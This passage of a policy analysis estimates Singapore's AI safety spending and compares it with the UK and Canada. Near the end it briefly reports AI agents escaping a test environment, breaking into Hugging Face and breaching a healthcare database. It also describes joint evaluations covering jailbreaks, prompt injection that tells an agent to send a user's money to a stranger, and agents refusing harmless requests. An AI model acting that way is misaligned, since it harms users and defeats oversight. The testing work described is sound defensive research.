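The middle estimate is that 40% of the grant, or S$20 million, pays for AI safety. Multiplying the two shares above by 40% gives 2% by yearly rate and 1.4% over the pledge's five years. Assuming one half instead gives 2.5% and 1.75%.

A flat 40% is too crude for the five-year figure, however, because the centre did most of its AI safety work after the pledge began. The estimate consists of S$10 million for research projects, S$2 million for innovation projects and S$8 million for staff and other costs. All the innovation projects and all the staff costs in the estimate fall after April 2024. If the research projects began in December 2023, the earliest possible date, and spent their money evenly over three years, four of their 36 months came before April 2024:

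- Research money spent before the pledge: S$10 million × 4 ÷ 36 = about S$1 million
- AI safety money inside the pledge's five years: S$20 million − S$1 million = S$19 million
- Share: S$19 million ÷ S$1,000 million = 1.9%

The same correction reduces the low estimate from S$8 million to about S$7 million and the high estimate from S$30 million to about S$29 million.

### Adding the research plan and chips

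Including the AI research plan doubles the capability total to S$2 billion, which halves the safety share. The whole grant would be 2.5% of that total, and the S$20 million for AI safety would be 1%.

The plan also runs later than the pledge. If its five years began in April 2025, four of them fall inside the pledge's five years:

- Research plan money inside the period: S$1,000 million × 4 ÷ 5 = S$800 million
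- Capability total: S$1,000 million + S$800 million = S$1,800 million
- Share: S$19 million ÷ S$1,800 million = 1.1%

The start date is uncertain. Lee traces part of the money to RIE2025, but the Government of Singapore describes the whole S$1 billion as committed under RIE2030, which began in April 2026. If the funding started then, only about S$600 million would fall inside the period, and the share would be 1.2%.

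If the plan and the pledge overlap only in talent spending, the overlap barely affects the safety share. Removing the pledge's S$27 million of published talent schemes from the capability total leaves the share at 1.1%.

Chip research has a larger effect: adding all S$1,663 million of it raises the capability total to S$3,463 million and lowers the share to 0.5%. This share is a lower limit, because some of the chip money falls outside the period and much of it has little to do with AI. Even the whole S$50 million grant would be 1.4% of the pledge, the research plan and the chip money combined, without adjusting for their different periods.

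The National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report* (2026) estimates that about S$2 billion of the RIE2025 budget, which ran from April 2021 to March 2026, went to AI. The S$20 million for AI safety came from the same budget and is about 1% of that amount, close to the 1.1% calculated from a different set of figures.

The check is useful because the S$2 billion is an estimate made at the end of a plan, after the government had moved money between programmes, so it is closer to actual spending than a pledge. But the close agreement is partly luck, because the estimate covers only research, not chips for companies, and the National Research Foundation says that spending tied to the use of AI in research would be higher.

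### Low, middle and high cases

The low case combines the low estimate for safety with the high total for capability, and the high case does the reverse. All three cases cover April 2024 to March 2029 and assume no renewal of the grant. The low case also assumes that the smaller AI programmes, worth S$763 million, spend all their money in those five years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
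| AI safety (S$ million) | 7 | 19 | 29 |
| AI capability without chips (S$ million) | 2,563 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| **Safety share** | **0.3%** | **1.1%** | **2.9%** |
| Safety share with all chip research | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In the middle case, Singapore has promised about S$95 for AI capability for every S$1 it has promised for AI safety. The high estimate of the safety share is about ten times the low one, but each would require several assumptions to err in the same direction, so the true share for this set of programmes is probably nearer the middle. All three cases leave out safety money that has no published total, which could affect the share more than anything in the table.

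### Widening the safety side

Each 5% of the research plan that goes to responsible AI is S$50 million, which equals the Digital Trust Centre's entire grant. A 2% share would match the S$20 million that the centre probably spends on AI safety.

Because this money is already in the capability total, it has to move from one side to the other. If 5% of the plan went to responsible AI, S$40 million of it would fall inside the period:

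- Safety: S$19 million + S$40 million = S$59 million
- Capability: S$1,800 million − S$40 million = S$1,760 million
- Share: S$59 million ÷ S$1,760 million = 3.4%

If the plan's funding were split equally among its parts and priorities, responsible AI would get about S$83 million. About S$67 million of that would fall inside the period, raising the safety share to 5%. If responsible AI got 20% of the plan, the safety share would be about 11%. There is no evidence for any of these allocations, but none would be strange for one of four named priorities.

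The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety has as large a budget as the Digital Trust Centre but adds less to the safety share, because only its deepfake research counts as AI safety. It has S$50 million over five years from RIE2025, including a top-up of S$30 million, according to Magzter's *NEW CENTRE TO HELP SPORE FIGHT ONLINE HARMS GETS 50M FUNDING*. If deepfake research were half of the centre's work and all the money fell within the period, it would add S$25 million and bring the share to 2.4%.

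Including the AI Verify Foundation's funding would probably change the result less. If IMDA gave the foundation S$1 million a year and half of that counted as safety, this would add S$2.5 million over five years and raise the safety share from 1.1% to 1.2%.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle case of 1.1% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Safety share |
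|---|---|
| Low estimate of the centre's AI safety work | 0.4% |
| High estimate of the centre's AI safety work | 1.6% |
| Every AI programme is new money | 0.7% |
| The 2024 pledge already includes all later programmes | 1.9% |
| All published chip research counts as AI capability | 0.5% |
| Grant renewed at S$10 million a year, 40% for AI safety | 1.4% |
| Half of the online safety centre's budget counts | 2.4% |
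| Responsible AI gets 5% of the research plan | 3.4% |
| Responsible AI gets about S$83 million of the plan | 5.0% |

The amount for responsible AI affects the share most. Renewing the grant would make little difference. Even if the government renewed it at the same rate and the centre then worked only on AI safety, the extra S$15 million would raise the share to only 1.9%.

Knowing the research plan's allocation to responsible AI would therefore narrow the range most. MDDI cites the need for flexibility as its reason for not disclosing allocations, but this is a much weaker reason to withhold the value of grants already awarded, since publishing that would not limit later choices.

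A rough answer from the ministry would be enough. If it said that responsible AI would receive no more than 1% of the plan, the middle share could rise to at most 1.5%. If it said at least 10%, the share would be at least 5.8%, twice the high case. Exact accounts from the Digital Trust Centre would help less, because they would only show where the share falls between 0.4% and 1.6%.

### Comparisons that mislead

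The grant and the pledge should be compared over the same period, because comparing a five-year total with a yearly figure produces the largest errors. The full S$50 million grant is 25% of the S$200 million that the pledge provides in a year, while one year of the grant is 1% of the whole pledge. The 1% result is close to the middle case only by coincidence, since it compares one year of the grant with five years of the pledge.

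Comparing a pledge with actual spending is a harder mistake to spot than comparing different periods, because both figures may cover the same dates. If the Digital Trust Centre spent its grant on schedule while the government spent the pledge at half the planned rate, safety's share of the money spent would be twice its share of the money promised. In descriptions of funding, "set aside", "commit" and "up to" refer to plans, "disbursed" refers to payments, and "invested" can refer to either.

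Budgets can also change greatly during a plan. RIE2025 began with S$0.6 billion for its digital economy sector, which includes the Digital Trust Centre, and ended with an estimated S$2 billion, according to the National Research Foundation. The same S$50 million grant is about 8% of the first figure and 2.5% of the second. Much of the increase came from a reserve the government held back for new opportunities. RIE2030 gives the sector S$1.2 billion at the start. That is 40% less than RIE2025's final budget but double its opening budget, which is the like-for-like comparison.

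The sector's S$2 billion is also easy to confuse with the S$2 billion that the foundation estimates for AI across all sectors.

Some headlines combine AI with another subject. EDB's *Singapore Budget 2024 initiatives and support measures to help businesses thrive* has a section called "S$3 billion for AI and finance", but only S$1 billion of that is for AI. Using the S$3 billion would understate the safety share, lowering the first ratio from 5% to 1.7%. Treating the whole S$50 million grant as AI safety money would overstate it.

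Combining figures from two reports can also give the wrong ratio, even when the reports don't contradict each other. ZDNET correctly converts the S$1 billion pledge to about US$742 million, but Digital Watch mistakenly gives the grant as US$50 million instead of S$50 million. Dividing Digital Watch's figure by ZDNET's gives 6.7% instead of 5%. Using the original announcements, both in Singapore dollars, avoids the problem.

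Using the wrong start date can also distort the safety share. If the grant's five years were counted from IMDA's announcement in July 2021 instead of its actual start, only about S$23 million would fall within the pledge's period, and the share would drop from 3.5% to 2.3%.

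## Adjusting for size and comparing with other countries

The Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million a year is about a fifteenth of what the United Kingdom now plans to spend on its AI Security Institute, and about half of what Canada seems to be giving its institute. Relative to population or the size of the economy, Singapore spends more than Canada but still less than the UK. Its lead over Canada depends on counting the centre's whole grant, including the money for privacy and digital identity.

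### Four ways to adjust for size

Dividing a budget by population gives spending per resident. This measure is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't account for how rich the residents are. Comparing countries this way also requires converting currencies, so a change in exchange rates can reverse the ranking of two countries even if their policies stay the same.

Dividing a country's AI safety budget by its GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year, shows how much it spends on safety relative to the size of its economy. Exchange rates don't affect the result because both figures are in the same currency. Safety budgets are so small next to GDP that the results are easier to read as dollars per million dollars of GDP than as percentages.

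AI safety's share of public research spending shows how much priority a government gives it relative to other research. This measure suits Singapore and the UK, which both fund their AI safety institutes from research budgets. Comparisons are less reliable if one country counts defence research or university funding in its total and another doesn't.

The last measure is the safety budget as a share of the same country's AI capability funding. It is useful for judging the balance between promoting AI and checking it, but it does not reflect the size of the country. A government that spent S$1 million on safety and S$2 million on capability would score 50%, far above any country discussed here, with an institute of perhaps half a dozen people.

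### Singapore on each measure

Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, according to the Government of Singapore's *Overall Population*. The grant therefore comes to S$1.61 per person a year.

That population includes 1.98 million foreigners without permanent residence, most of them workers. Dividing by only the 4.23 million citizens and permanent residents would give S$2.36. This higher figure is not comparable with the British and Canadian figures below, because the populations used for those countries include foreign residents.

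Singapore's GDP was about S$730 billion in 2024. This is consistent with the RIE2030 plan, in which research spending of S$7.4 billion a year is about 1% of GDP. The grant is 0.0014% of GDP, or S$14 for every S$1 million. GDP has grown since 2024 in Singapore and the other countries, so their current shares are slightly lower.

The RIE2025 budget, which funds the grant, averaged S$5.6 billion a year. The grant is 0.18% of that. The share would be 0.14% under RIE2030, but that budget is the right comparison only for a renewed grant.

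For an international comparison of safety spending as a share of AI capability spending, the better figure for Singapore is the 2.5% that includes the AI research plan, because the British and Canadian totals below also combine several programmes.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release, and studies how to reduce the risks. It has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026).

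The institute's budget has its own line in the department's research plans. DSIT (2025) gives £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant to maintain current operations. The department therefore planned a slightly smaller budget, with nothing added for inflation.

That changed in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million but didn't say over how many years. If the money covers the same four years as the £240 million, the budget rises to an average of £90 million a year. If it covers only the last three, the budget is £100 million in each of those years.

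Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to US$161 million. With the US dollar at about S$1.28, a pound is worth roughly S$1.72. The UK has about 69 million people, so the two budgets compare as follows:

- Before October 2026: £60 million = S$103 million, or S$1.50 per person
- With the new money: £90 million = S$155 million, or S$2.24 per person

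Before the October announcement, Singapore spent slightly more per person than the UK. A rise of 8% in the pound would have erased that lead, and in 2025/26 the UK's £66 million was worth about S$1.65 per person, slightly more than Singapore's figure. The new £120 million puts the UK ahead even without a timetable, because the UK would have to spread it over more than 20 years for Singapore to stay level.

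The UK's GDP was about £2.9 trillion in 2024. The original budget is £21 per £1 million of GDP and the enlarged budget is £31, so the UK was already well ahead of Singapore on this measure before October.

For research spending, the right total is the £86 billion that the government has set aside for public research over the four years from 2026/27, a period confirmed by UKRI, the main public research funder. The institute's original £240 million is 0.28% of that total, and £360 million would be 0.42%. The share was similar the previous year, at 0.32% (£66 million out of £20.4 billion). Using DSIT's research budget of £58.5 billion instead would raise the 0.28% to 0.41%, but that budget leaves out research paid for by other ministries, which Singapore's RIE plans include.

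Highways Magazine reports that the UK has £2 billion for its AI action plan from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The money pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research, and for courses, fellowships and the use of AI in public services. It also includes the institute's £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Counting that sum as safety spending leaves £1,760 million for capability, so safety spending is 14% of capability spending.

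UKRI has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Some of this may overlap with the spending already counted, because the UK government says the figure includes work UKRI carries out for DSIT. If none of it does, capability spending is £3,360 million and the ratio falls to 7%.

The extra £120 million raises the range to between 11% and 20%, but the October package, worth more than £700 million in total, also included new capability money. Koopman lists some of it in the City AM article described below. Even if everything in a £700 million package except the institute's share counted as capability spending, the ratio would still be about 9%, more than three times Singapore's 2.5%.

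### Canada

Canada is a useful comparison because its 2024 budget funded computing and a safety institute in the same package. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) puts the institute's initial budget at C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, almost the same as Singapore's grant, though Canada has nearly seven times as many people.

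Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, sets out the rest of the package:

| Item in the 2024 package | C$ million | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | 2,000 | Capability |
| Support for AI start-ups and adoption | 200 | Capability |
| Help for smaller companies to build AI products | 100 | Capability |
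| Support for workers affected by AI | 50 | Neither |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | Safety |

Funding for Canada's safety institute equals 2.2% of the C$2.3 billion for capability. Canada promised C$40 for computing for every C$1 for the institute. Comparing Singapore's S$500 million for computing with the whole S$50 million grant gives a ratio of 10 to 1, although the two sums come from separate announcements.

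The briefing also breaks down the C$2 billion for computing. Up to C$700 million is for private projects, up to C$300 million helps companies pay for computing time, and up to C$1 billion is for public machines, including C$705 million for one supercomputer. By May 2026, the government had assigned C$66 million of the C$300 million to 44 projects. Singapore has published no comparable breakdown for nearly half of its pledge.

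In June 2026, Canada launched a new national strategy with another C$50 million for the institute. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) says the strategy runs for five years and the institute will carry out more evaluations of AI models. The briefing doesn't give a period for the new funding. Spreading it over the strategy's five years would add C$10 million a year and double the annual budget to C$20 million until the original funding runs out.

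Doubling the institute's budget didn't raise safety's share of the money, because the rest of the strategy was large too. The institute's new C$50 million is again about 2.2% of the more than C$2.3 billion for training, adoption and start-ups reported in CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. It is a smaller share of capability money if the strategy also pays for other AI programmes. Avi Lewis, leader of the opposition New Democratic Party, called the strategy "light on the right guardrails".

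Canadian totals can be misread in the same ways as Singapore's. The 2025 budget proposed C$925.6 million for public AI computing, but the government had already provided for C$800 million of that, so only C$125.6 million was new. Two separate sums of C$700 million are also for computing, one for private projects in the 2024 package and another in the 2026 strategy for smaller companies. Adding the new C$125.6 million to both packages lowers the ratio only slightly, to 2.1%.

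Canada has about 41 million people and had a GDP of about C$3.1 trillion in 2024. At an exchange rate of S$0.93 per Canadian dollar, roughly the 2025 average, C$20 million a year is S$0.45 per person, or C$6 per C$1 million of GDP. Without the new money, both figures would be half as large.

Canada's share of public research spending is harder to establish. C$20 million would equal Singapore's 0.18% if Canada's public research budget were about C$11 billion a year, and a larger budget would put Canada below Singapore. Canada's rank could depend on whether the budget includes provincial spending and university funding, so the table has no entry for Canada on this measure.

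### Where Singapore ranks

The table uses the whole S$10 million for Singapore. It assumes the UK's new money covers four years and Canada's covers five. The per-person figures are in Singapore dollars, and the GDP figures are in each country's own currency.

| Measure | Singapore | UK before October 2026 | UK with new money | Canada with new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | S$10 million | £60 million | £90 million | C$20 million |
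| Yearly budget in S$ | 10 million | 103 million | 155 million | 19 million |
| Per person | S$1.61 | S$1.50 | S$2.24 | S$0.45 |
| Per million of GDP | 14 | 21 | 31 | 6 |
| Share of public research spending | 0.18% | 0.28% | 0.42% | – |
| Ratio to AI capability money | 2.5% | 7% to 14% | 9% to 20% | 2.2% |

Before any adjustment, Singapore has the smallest budget of the three countries. It ranks second, behind the UK, both per person and as a share of GDP. Its budget is more than three times Canada's per person and about twice Canada's as a share of GDP. Singapore is also behind the UK on research spending.

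Singapore and Canada are too close to rank on the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. Singapore's ratio is 2.5% if the pledge and the research plan fund all the smaller AI programmes. If those programmes receive additional funding instead, the ratio falls to 1.8%, below Canada's.

The gap between Singapore and the UK also varies with the measure. Compared with the UK's original £60 million, Singapore's budget was 8% larger per person (S$1.61 versus S$1.50) but a third smaller as a share of GDP. Its share was smaller because Singapore's GDP per person is much higher, at about S$118,000 a year compared with about S$72,000 in the UK at the exchange rate used here.

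However, GDP may exaggerate what Singapore can afford, because it includes the profits that foreign companies earn from factories there, much of which goes to owners abroad. The state can tax those profits, but it often chooses to tax them lightly, as the investment incentives show. A measure based on residents' income would probably put Singapore somewhat closer to the UK.

Matching the UK's enlarged budget per person would cost Singapore about S$14 million a year. Matching it as a share of GDP, or as a share of research spending under RIE2025, would cost about S$23 million.

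### Replacing the grant with the AI safety estimate

Counting the whole S$10 million grant as AI safety spending favours Singapore, because the grant also pays for other work, while the British and Canadian institutes concentrate on AI. The estimates of the centre's spending on AI safety are S$1.6 million (low), S$4 million (middle) and S$6 million (high) a year.

| Amount used for Singapore | Per person | Per million of GDP | Share of research spending | Ratio to capability money |
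|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant, S$10 million a year | S$1.61 | 14 | 0.18% | 2.5% |
| High estimate, S$6 million | S$0.97 | 8 | 0.11% | 1.5% |
| Middle estimate, S$4 million | S$0.64 | 5 | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| Low estimate, S$1.6 million | S$0.26 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Canada, for comparison | S$0.45 | 6 | – | 2.2% |

With the middle estimate, Singapore stays second in safety spending per person but falls behind Canada in safety spending as a share of GDP, again because Singapore's output per person is high. Singapore ranks third in the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, at less than half of Canada's figure.

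Singapore ranks third on all three measures that include Canada if the low estimate is used, and stays second per person and by GDP if the high estimate is used. The UK stays well ahead in every case. Its enlarged budget is more than twice Singapore's high estimate per person and almost four times that estimate as a share of GDP.

Singapore's claim to second place by GDP is therefore weak, and it also depends on the timing of Canada's new money. If Canada used the extra C$50 million to run the institute for longer instead of enlarging it, the yearly budget would stay at C$10 million, or C$3 per C$1 million of GDP. Singapore would then keep second place with the middle estimate and lose it only with the low one. The briefing describes the money as expanding the institute's capabilities, which makes a larger yearly budget more likely.

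These figures compare one institute with another, so they leave out safety research elsewhere. For Singapore, the largest omission is the responsible AI work in the research plan. If that work received S$83 million, its share under an even split, adding it to the middle estimate would bring Singapore to about S$3.30 per person, above the figure for the UK's institute. But a fair comparison would then also have to include the safety research that UKRI and other British funders pay for.

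### Other countries with institutes

Four other countries have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, but their figures are too old or too incomplete for the ranking.

| Country | Body | Budget | In the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million in total, announced in late 2025 | No, yearly rate not assessed |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the standards agency NIST | up to US$10 million for fiscal 2024, under its earlier name | No, figure too old |
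| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | not assessed | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in the research institute ETRI | not assessed | No |

The choice of measure can matter a lot for a large country like the United States. US$10 million would be about S$13 million, which is more than Singapore's grant in total but only about S$0.04 per person for a population of roughly 340 million. The figure dates from the institute's first year, so it doesn't show what the United States spends now.

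Another small, rich country would be a better comparison for Singapore than any of these, but none appears to have both a comparable institute and a published budget. Singapore was the only small, rich country among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Denmark is also rich and has a similar population, but it can rely partly on the European Union's AI Office. A newer institute could exist outside the network.

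Singapore ranks second of three, but the other two countries have about seven and eleven times its population, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether Singapore spends an unusual amount for a state of its size.

### Why institute budgets are hard to compare

An institute's budget often leaves out the pay of some people who work for it. In Singapore, the main example is IMDA's staff. In Canada, the research body CIFAR runs the institute's grants for outside experts, and the National Research Council carries out the institute's projects for the government. If the council pays some of the researchers on those projects from its ordinary budget, the institute costs more than C$20 million a year. The UK's institute is part of a ministry, which may cover costs such as offices and legal advice.

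The three bodies also divide their money differently. The Digital Trust Centre could award about half of its grant to projects at universities and public institutes. The British institute has a large technical staff of its own. If a hundred staff cost £200,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, they would account for £20 million a year. That is a third of even the institute's original budget, leaving two-thirds for computing, research grants and other expenses. Two countries could therefore spend the same amount and have institutes of very different sizes, depending on how much they give out in grants.

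Free computing also makes budgets harder to compare. Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, which an institute may get from a national supercomputer or from the company whose model it is testing. This support may not appear in the institute's budget. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, has £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Like the cloud credits for companies in Singapore, these are private support and don't count as public spending, but they let a lab do much more than its public budget suggests.

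Security spending causes the largest differences in the totals. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, describes the British package of October 2026 as more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms". Only £120 million of it is for the institute. The other security items are:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including the new lab
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
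- £60 million for a "cyber shield" that uses AI to defend British networks
- £40 million for a unit that detects and responds to AI agents operating outside human control
- £24 million for cybersecurity in public services such as hospitals and schools

Together with the institute's money, these come to £479 million, four times the institute's share. By the definitions used for Singapore, the £40 million unit is clearly safety spending, because it is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Spread over four years, that money would raise the UK's figure from S$2.24 to about S$2.50 per person. The cyber shield is closer to capability spending, like the part of Singapore's AI security programme that uses AI to defend networks. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, including natural ones, so most of its work is not aimed at reducing harm from AI.

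Comparing the UK's whole £479 million with only the Digital Trust Centre's grant would make Singapore look far worse than it should. A fair comparison using the whole UK figure would also have to include Singapore's spending on cybersecurity and disease surveillance, and would then measure national security more than AI safety.

All the figures are also planned amounts. DSIT describes its allocations as a guide that may not match final spending, and says it can move money between years. The UK has published a budget for its institute until March 2030, two and a half years after Singapore's grant ends, so the ranking can't yet cover those years.

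## Judging how much a small state should spend on AI safety

Whether Singapore spends enough on AI safety depends on what the money is for: testing advanced models, adding to the world's safety research, protecting people in Singapore who use AI, or attracting business. Ranking Singapore against the UK and Canada can't show whether it spends enough, because all three could be spending too little.

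### What a testing team costs

A team that can test a leading AI model needs roughly the same staff and computing power in Singapore as in the UK. If such a team has a minimum useful size, a small state must either spend a larger share of its income on one than a large state does or go without a team.

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and 100 or more technical staff, which is at most £660,000 (about S$1.14 million) per technical post. That amount also covers other expenses, such as policy staff and grants. Salaries alone would cost much less. At the £200,000 each assumed earlier for British staff, 20 researchers would cost S$6.9 million a year.

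Running the tests costs extra. An AI agent has to work through hundreds of tasks, and the tester usually pays the developer for all the text the model reads and writes. One research group spent about US$40,000 to run nine models once through nine sets of tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times, to measure how reliable the models are, would cost about US$320,000, or S$45,500 per model. Hard tasks are expensive even when the model fails. Running nine models on *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, cost US$125,606, and 62% of that went on unsuccessful runs.

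Putting ten models a year through both sets of tests would cost only about S$0.6 million. But cheap tests can miss a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit on each hacking task from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 50 million. The longest tasks that the best models could complete four times out of five then went from about two hours of expert human work to about 14 hours. If every test used 20 times as much computing, the total cost would rise to almost S$13 million. That is an upper limit, since models finish easy tasks early.

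| Yearly cost of a small testing team | S$ million |
|---|---|
| 20 researchers at an assumed £200,000 each | 6.9 |
| Tests on ten models, ordinary limits | 0.6 |
| **Total with ordinary limits** | **7.5** |
| **Total with 20 times the computing** | **19.6** |
| 20 posts at the British institute's full cost | 22.7 |

The cheapest version would cost S$10 for every S$1 million of Singapore's GDP, compared with S$1.50 for every S$1 million of the UK's. It would fit within the Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million a year. But it would cost almost twice the S$4 million a year that the centre probably spends on AI safety, so Singapore would need to add money or take it from privacy and identity research.

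This argument is weaker if countries can divide the work. The British institute gives away many of its testing tools, and a small state could use them to run only the tests that nobody else is likely to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay to repeat the same tests because earlier testers published only a final score. Sharing full results would let a small budget cover more tests. A state that relies on shared results still needs a few people who can tell a good test from a bad one, but fewer than 20.

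### Leaving safety research to larger countries

A published method for detecting a dangerous model helps every country, including those that paid nothing for it, so small states may decide to let large ones pay. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) analysed this problem for military alliances and other international organisations. They assumed that nations act in their own interest and that all members share what joint projects produce. They predicted that members would spend too little in total and that the larger ones would pay more than their proportional share.

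Suppose, for example, that two countries fund safety research that both can use, and each further S$1 million is worth less than the one before. If they have spent S$Q million in total, the next S$1 million is worth S$90 million ÷ Q to the large country and S$10 million ÷ Q to the small one. The large country keeps paying until Q reaches 90, when another S$1 million brings it S$1 million in benefit. That same S$1 million would be worth only about S$0.11 million to the small country, so the small country pays nothing, although it gets a tenth of the benefit. Their combined benefit, minus what they spend, would be highest at a total of S$100 million. The example is extreme, and in less simple versions the small country pays something but less than its share.

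NATO's defence budgets in 1964 roughly fit the prediction. In the figures reproduced in *International Alliances*, the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7% and Denmark 3.3%. Turkey was an exception, spending 5.8% even though its economy was smaller than Denmark's. It bordered the Soviet Union, so its army protected Turkey itself as well as the alliance. Later versions of the theory allow for such private benefits, which give a small member a reason to pay.

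AI safety budgets are weaker evidence, partly because the ranking covers only three countries, too few to test the theory. The UK has the largest economy of the three and spends the largest share of it on its institute, as the theory predicts. Canada has a larger economy than Singapore, so the theory predicts that it spends a larger share too, but it does so only if Singapore's figure is the S$4 million estimate and not the whole grant.

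Changes over time would be more informative. The UK promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026, and Singapore has to decide about its own grant by September 2027. A smaller grant would be good evidence of free-riding if the budget papers cited foreign research as a reason, while a larger grant for work that Singapore gives away would count against it. Singapore already lets anyone use some of its published work, including the Moonshot testing tool. Sharing this work is hard to explain as pure free-riding, though it could still be self-interested if the free tools improve the country's reputation.

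Free-riding also has a practical limit, because larger countries won't do all the work Singapore needs. The UK has little reason to test whether a chatbot is safe in Malay. And a government can keep what it learns from testing an unreleased model to itself, so a country that did not take part may never see the results.

### Spending according to how much a country uses AI

Singapore trains few, if any, of the world's most advanced models, but it uses them heavily. It ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's Claude relative to population, at nearly six times the expected level, according to company figures that Koh reports. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, use Claude Code to write and maintain software. The government aims to excel at turning AI capabilities into economic and social value, according to *Countries can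 find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026).

On this view, Singapore should focus its safety spending on how it uses AI. It has more to lose from a faulty agent in a bank or a ministry than from a mistake in training a model abroad. The state also has more influence over how its own agencies and companies use AI than over what developers do in California. Much of its safety work already focuses on use. In October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

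But testing products in use doesn't cover every danger. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Checks on deployed products would not have caught the agents, because they were still being tested. Two months later, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI bot had breached an Australian healthcare database in June, showing that a country can be harmed by an AI system developed abroad.

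Heavy use of AI is a good reason to put deployed systems first, but the models behind them shouldn't be ignored. A fault in a model that thousands of public servants use could affect many services at once, and testing each service separately might find it only after the damage had begun. Heavy use is also a better guide to where the money should go than to how much is enough.

### A reputation that pays for itself

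Safety spending may also bring in business. Teo argues that building safeguards alongside adoption lets people use AI with confidence, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). When Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October 2026, Dale Finlay, who runs its business in Southeast Asia, said talent and trust had made the country one of Claude's strongest markets.

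The sums are modest. At the 17% corporate tax rate, about S$59 million of extra taxable profit a year would cover the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant. Singapore's banks and technology companies could plausibly earn that much more if customers trusted their AI products, but it would be hard to show that safety work caused the increase. Anthropic also cited Singapore's technical talent and research institutions, and it had only 12 local job openings when its office opened.

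The usual reply is that money spent to attract companies tends to fund the research companies want. A business wants to know whether its chatbot leaks customer data, but it may be much less interested in research that could delay a model's release or lead to stricter rules. A government that hopes to host AI companies could also hesitate to publish results that embarrass one of them.

Singapore also has a financial interest in one AI developer, Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. The digital ministry has since agreed to help evaluate Anthropic's models. GIC and the ministry are separate bodies, and there is no evidence that the investment has affected any test. Still, outsiders would find a favourable result easier to believe if the testers published their methods and were free to publish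 unfavourable results.

A reputation for safety can also work against this bias, because it is valuable only if people believe it, and they would soon stop trusting an institute that never found a serious fault. The business case is strongest for tests that both protect users and reassure customers, and weakest for research into dangers that may never affect a product. A state that paid only for work with a commercial return would probably neglect such research.

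### What the joint tests found

Singapore got its most concrete results from tests it ran with other countries' institutes. After a pilot with the United States and the UK in November 2024, it led a larger exercise to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language checked its ratings.

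Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The safeguards worked worst against jailbreaking and best against requests to violate intellectual property. In Malay, Mandarin and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, which a simple count of warnings would have missed. The results come from a single run of two models, and most languages had few human reviewers, so they are better evidence about how to test than about AI models in general.

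The next exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to read a file that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent ignores the hidden instruction. The testers used simulated tools, so no real money could move.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the fraud and leakage tasks on average across nine languages, and the other passed 23%. A failure didn't always mean harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Each language had only 156 tasks, so chance alone could move a score of 46% by about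 eight points in either direction.

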